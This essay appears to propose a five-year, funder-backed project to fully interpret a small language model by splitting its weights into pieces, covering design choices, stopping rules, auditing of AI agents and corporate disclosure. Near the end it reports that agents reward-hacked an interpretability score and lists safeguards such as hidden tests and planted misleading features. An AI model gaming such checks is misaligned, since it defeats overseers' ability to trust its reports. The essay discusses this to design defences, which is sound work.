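Suppose a funder wants a complete description of one small language model within five years. It would have a promising method to start from. Bushnaq, who suggested judging autoencoders by how much training their errors undo, has since helped Goodfire develop a way of splitting up a model's weights rather than its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The method rewrites each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

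W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern in the incoming activations (v) and writes one pattern out (u). The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed at any point in a text. The model should also keep working when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Training produced about 10,000 pieces in use, about 205 of which were needed at a time.

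A project team could use these pieces as its unit because their number seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Two activation-based methods they tested kept producing more features as the limit was raised.

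The project would have to determine which parts of the model are needed to predict the next word at any point in a text, and what each part does. Reviewers could check the answer by removing parts, unlike an answer to a question such as "how does the model understand language?"

Researchers use "completeness" for two experiments. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a completeness test replaces everything outside an explanation with baseline values and checks whether the behavior survives. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls its version of that test "faithfulness" and uses "completeness" for a test that removes the circuit and checks whether the behavior collapses. The project should run both tests, because a circuit can pass the first even when a backup circuit elsewhere can produce the same behavior.

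Bushnaq and colleagues report how much of the whole model's original training the pieces recover, as in Bushnaq's test of autoencoders. All the pieces together recovered 82 percent. The needed pieces alone recovered between 8 and 12 percent, and adding a random share of the others raised this to 27 percent. The rebuilt model broke down when an algorithm searched long enough for the most damaging removals. The project's main target could be to recover 50 percent with only the needed pieces.

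That score would not test the written descriptions. To test them, the reviewers could hold back a set of passages and ask someone who has read only the descriptions to predict the effect of removing particular pieces. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends adding prompts designed to bring out alternative mechanisms, which ordinary text may rarely trigger.

At half an hour each, people could check all 10,000 pieces in 5,000 hours, or less than three person-years. Checking the connections would take far longer, because 10,000 pieces make about 50 million possible pairs. At five minutes each, the pairs would take about 2,300 person-years, so software would have to find the ones that matter. Five checkers working for five years could check every piece and about 1 percent of the pairs.

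The table shows the whole design. The project is an FRO with staff, budget and duration in the middle of Convergent's usual ranges. "Supported" means at least one brain-mapping case favors the choice, "contested" means the cases conflict or the researchers disagree, and "guess" means there is little evidence.

| Choice | Design | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Four layers and about 67 million weights, all public from the first day | Contested. Google DeepMind's team doubts that lessons from tiny models carry over |
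| Unit | Pieces of the weights | Contested. Cammarata and others favor neurons |
| Question | Which pieces does each prediction need, and what do they do? | Supported. FlyEM had a checkable goal and the Human Brain Project did not |
| Completeness | Recover 50 percent of training with only the needed pieces, and predict the effects of removals from the descriptions | Guess. Nobody knows what score is within reach |
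| Products | Year 1: one layer. Year 2: all the pieces. Year 3: checked descriptions. Year 4: connections. Year 5: the same for a second model trained from a different random start | Supported. FlyEM's partial maps were useful, and a second fly showed which findings were typical |
| Staff | 20 people: a director, an operations manager, 5 researchers, 6 engineers, 5 checkers, and 2 people to handle releases and help outside users | Guess, adapted from FlyEM's 22 |
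| Budget | $35 million, committed for all five years | Contested. Janelia funded FlyEM for two years at a time |
| Release | Publish each version with its code, date and known errors, and let anyone use it | Supported by Janelia, the Allen Institute and FlyWire |
| Who allocates money | The director, within a yearly budget approved by a board on which nobody receives project money | Supported. The Human Brain Project did the opposite |
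| Who tests the results | An outside group with its own hidden tests | Supported. Sandia did this for MICrONS |
| Who reviews progress | The same five scientists throughout, named publicly, at least one of them a known skeptic | Guess. Frégnac wants the same reviewers throughout, but none of the cases tried it |
| When to stop | After 18 months, if two runs of the method share fewer than half their pieces. After 30 months, if the needed pieces recover less than 25 percent of training | Guess. FROs use such points, but these numbers are untested |
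| Afterward | A named institution agrees before the start to keep the archive running | Supported. The Human Brain Project's platform nearly lost its funding at the end |

The funding term is the hardest choice in the table. Two-year terms kept FlyEM accountable, but Janelia could keep its staff between terms, which an independent nonprofit might not be able to do. Five years of committed funding with two stopping points gives staff more security while still letting reviewers end a failing project.

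The stopping rule also has to hold up against objections from staff. By the 18th month, twenty people's jobs will depend on passing the test, and they will be able to think of reasons why it was unfair. The director should therefore agree to the numbers before hiring anyone, and the reviewers should run the test. If the project stops, it should publish its pieces and its failed comparisons, and return the remaining money. The published work would still be useful to the groups working on other units.

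A team could reasonably argue for starting with an 18-month grant competition, because researchers disagree about which units to divide a model into. Funders could give three groups about $2 million each to divide the same model in different ways, then build the project around the winning method. This would delay the project by a year or two but cost less than building a 20-person organization around the wrong units.

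### If AI agents do most of the work

Agents already write and revise feature descriptions, so the five checkers in the table may be more than the project needs for checking but fewer than it needs for auditing. The agents could describe every piece several times, examine many more of the 50 million pairs, and finish some stages in weeks. The best form of organization would also change, because with agents a single small team could do the annotation that once took a consortium. Other laboratories would then be involved mainly to check that team's work independently.

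The main new risk is that the errors are no longer independent. Fifty proofreaders make different mistakes, while one model may make the same mistake on thousands of pieces. Barez and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- People review a random sample, such as 5 percent, without knowing which descriptions software has flagged or already confirmed.
- The system writes each description more than once, with different models or settings, and sends disagreements to a person.
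- Auditors plant features designed to mislead the system and see whether it falls for them.
- The system also describes parts that people already understand, and every release reports the estimated error rate.

For this project, a 5 percent sample is 500 pieces, or 250 hours of work. If 20 percent of the sampled descriptions were wrong, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 16 and 24 percent. The team would then have to fix the agents and run them again.

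The agents may also learn to pass the tests without doing what the tests are meant to measure. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) found this kind of reward hacking when it had agents improve models against an interpretability score, though the score still predicted how useful the models were later. The risk of reward hacking is a good reason to hide the reviewers' passages from the agents and to change the passages between stages. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents record the hypotheses they tried and the tests they ran, and the project should publish such records, much as FlyWire keeps every edit.

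Before giving an agent a large share of the work, the team could compare candidates on *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents find features using autoencoder tools. The team would need a similar test for pieces of weights.

People would still define the question, decide what counts as an error, investigate strange cases and decide at each stopping point whether to continue. A project like this might need ten people rather than twenty, and two or three years rather than five, though these figures are guesses. The first stopping point could come after six months, and the money saved could pay a second team to repeat the work with agents built on another company's model.

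### What a company would have to publish

A company could run the same project on one of its own models with more computing power and better-paid staff. Outsiders could not check the result by opening the model, so the company would have to give them other ways to test it:

1. The code for the method, and its results on an open-weight model. Outsiders could rerun these in full, which would show whether the method works at all.
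2. Every description, the exact model version it applies to, and whether a person or an experiment has confirmed it. Barez and colleagues want regulators to treat unconfirmed AI descriptions as weak evidence, and to reassess earlier findings when a company retrains the model.
3. The completeness scores, along with the record of the model's error during training. Without that record, nobody can work out what share of the training the description recovers. If the company considers it a trade secret, an outside evaluator could do the calculation.
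4. Predictions that any customer can test. If the map shows that the model treats two kinds of request alike, the company can say so in advance, and outsiders can send it both kinds.
5. Experiments on request. Outsiders would propose interventions, such as switching off a named part, and the company's staff would run them and publish the results. The Allen Institute's OpenScope already works this way.
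6. The date when the company will retire the model, and a promise to keep it running for evaluators until they finish.

The fifth item is the most useful, but it is also the easiest to abuse because the company would choose what to run and report. An independent panel should pick the experiments, as in OpenScope, and evaluators should watch some of them being run.

Companies may have good reason to hold some of this back, since a detailed map could show attackers which parts of a model to target. Barez and colleagues list malicious use among the risks of interpretability research. A company could give the sensitive descriptions only to evaluators, as long as it published how many it withheld and let the evaluators report whether those descriptions were as accurate as the public ones.
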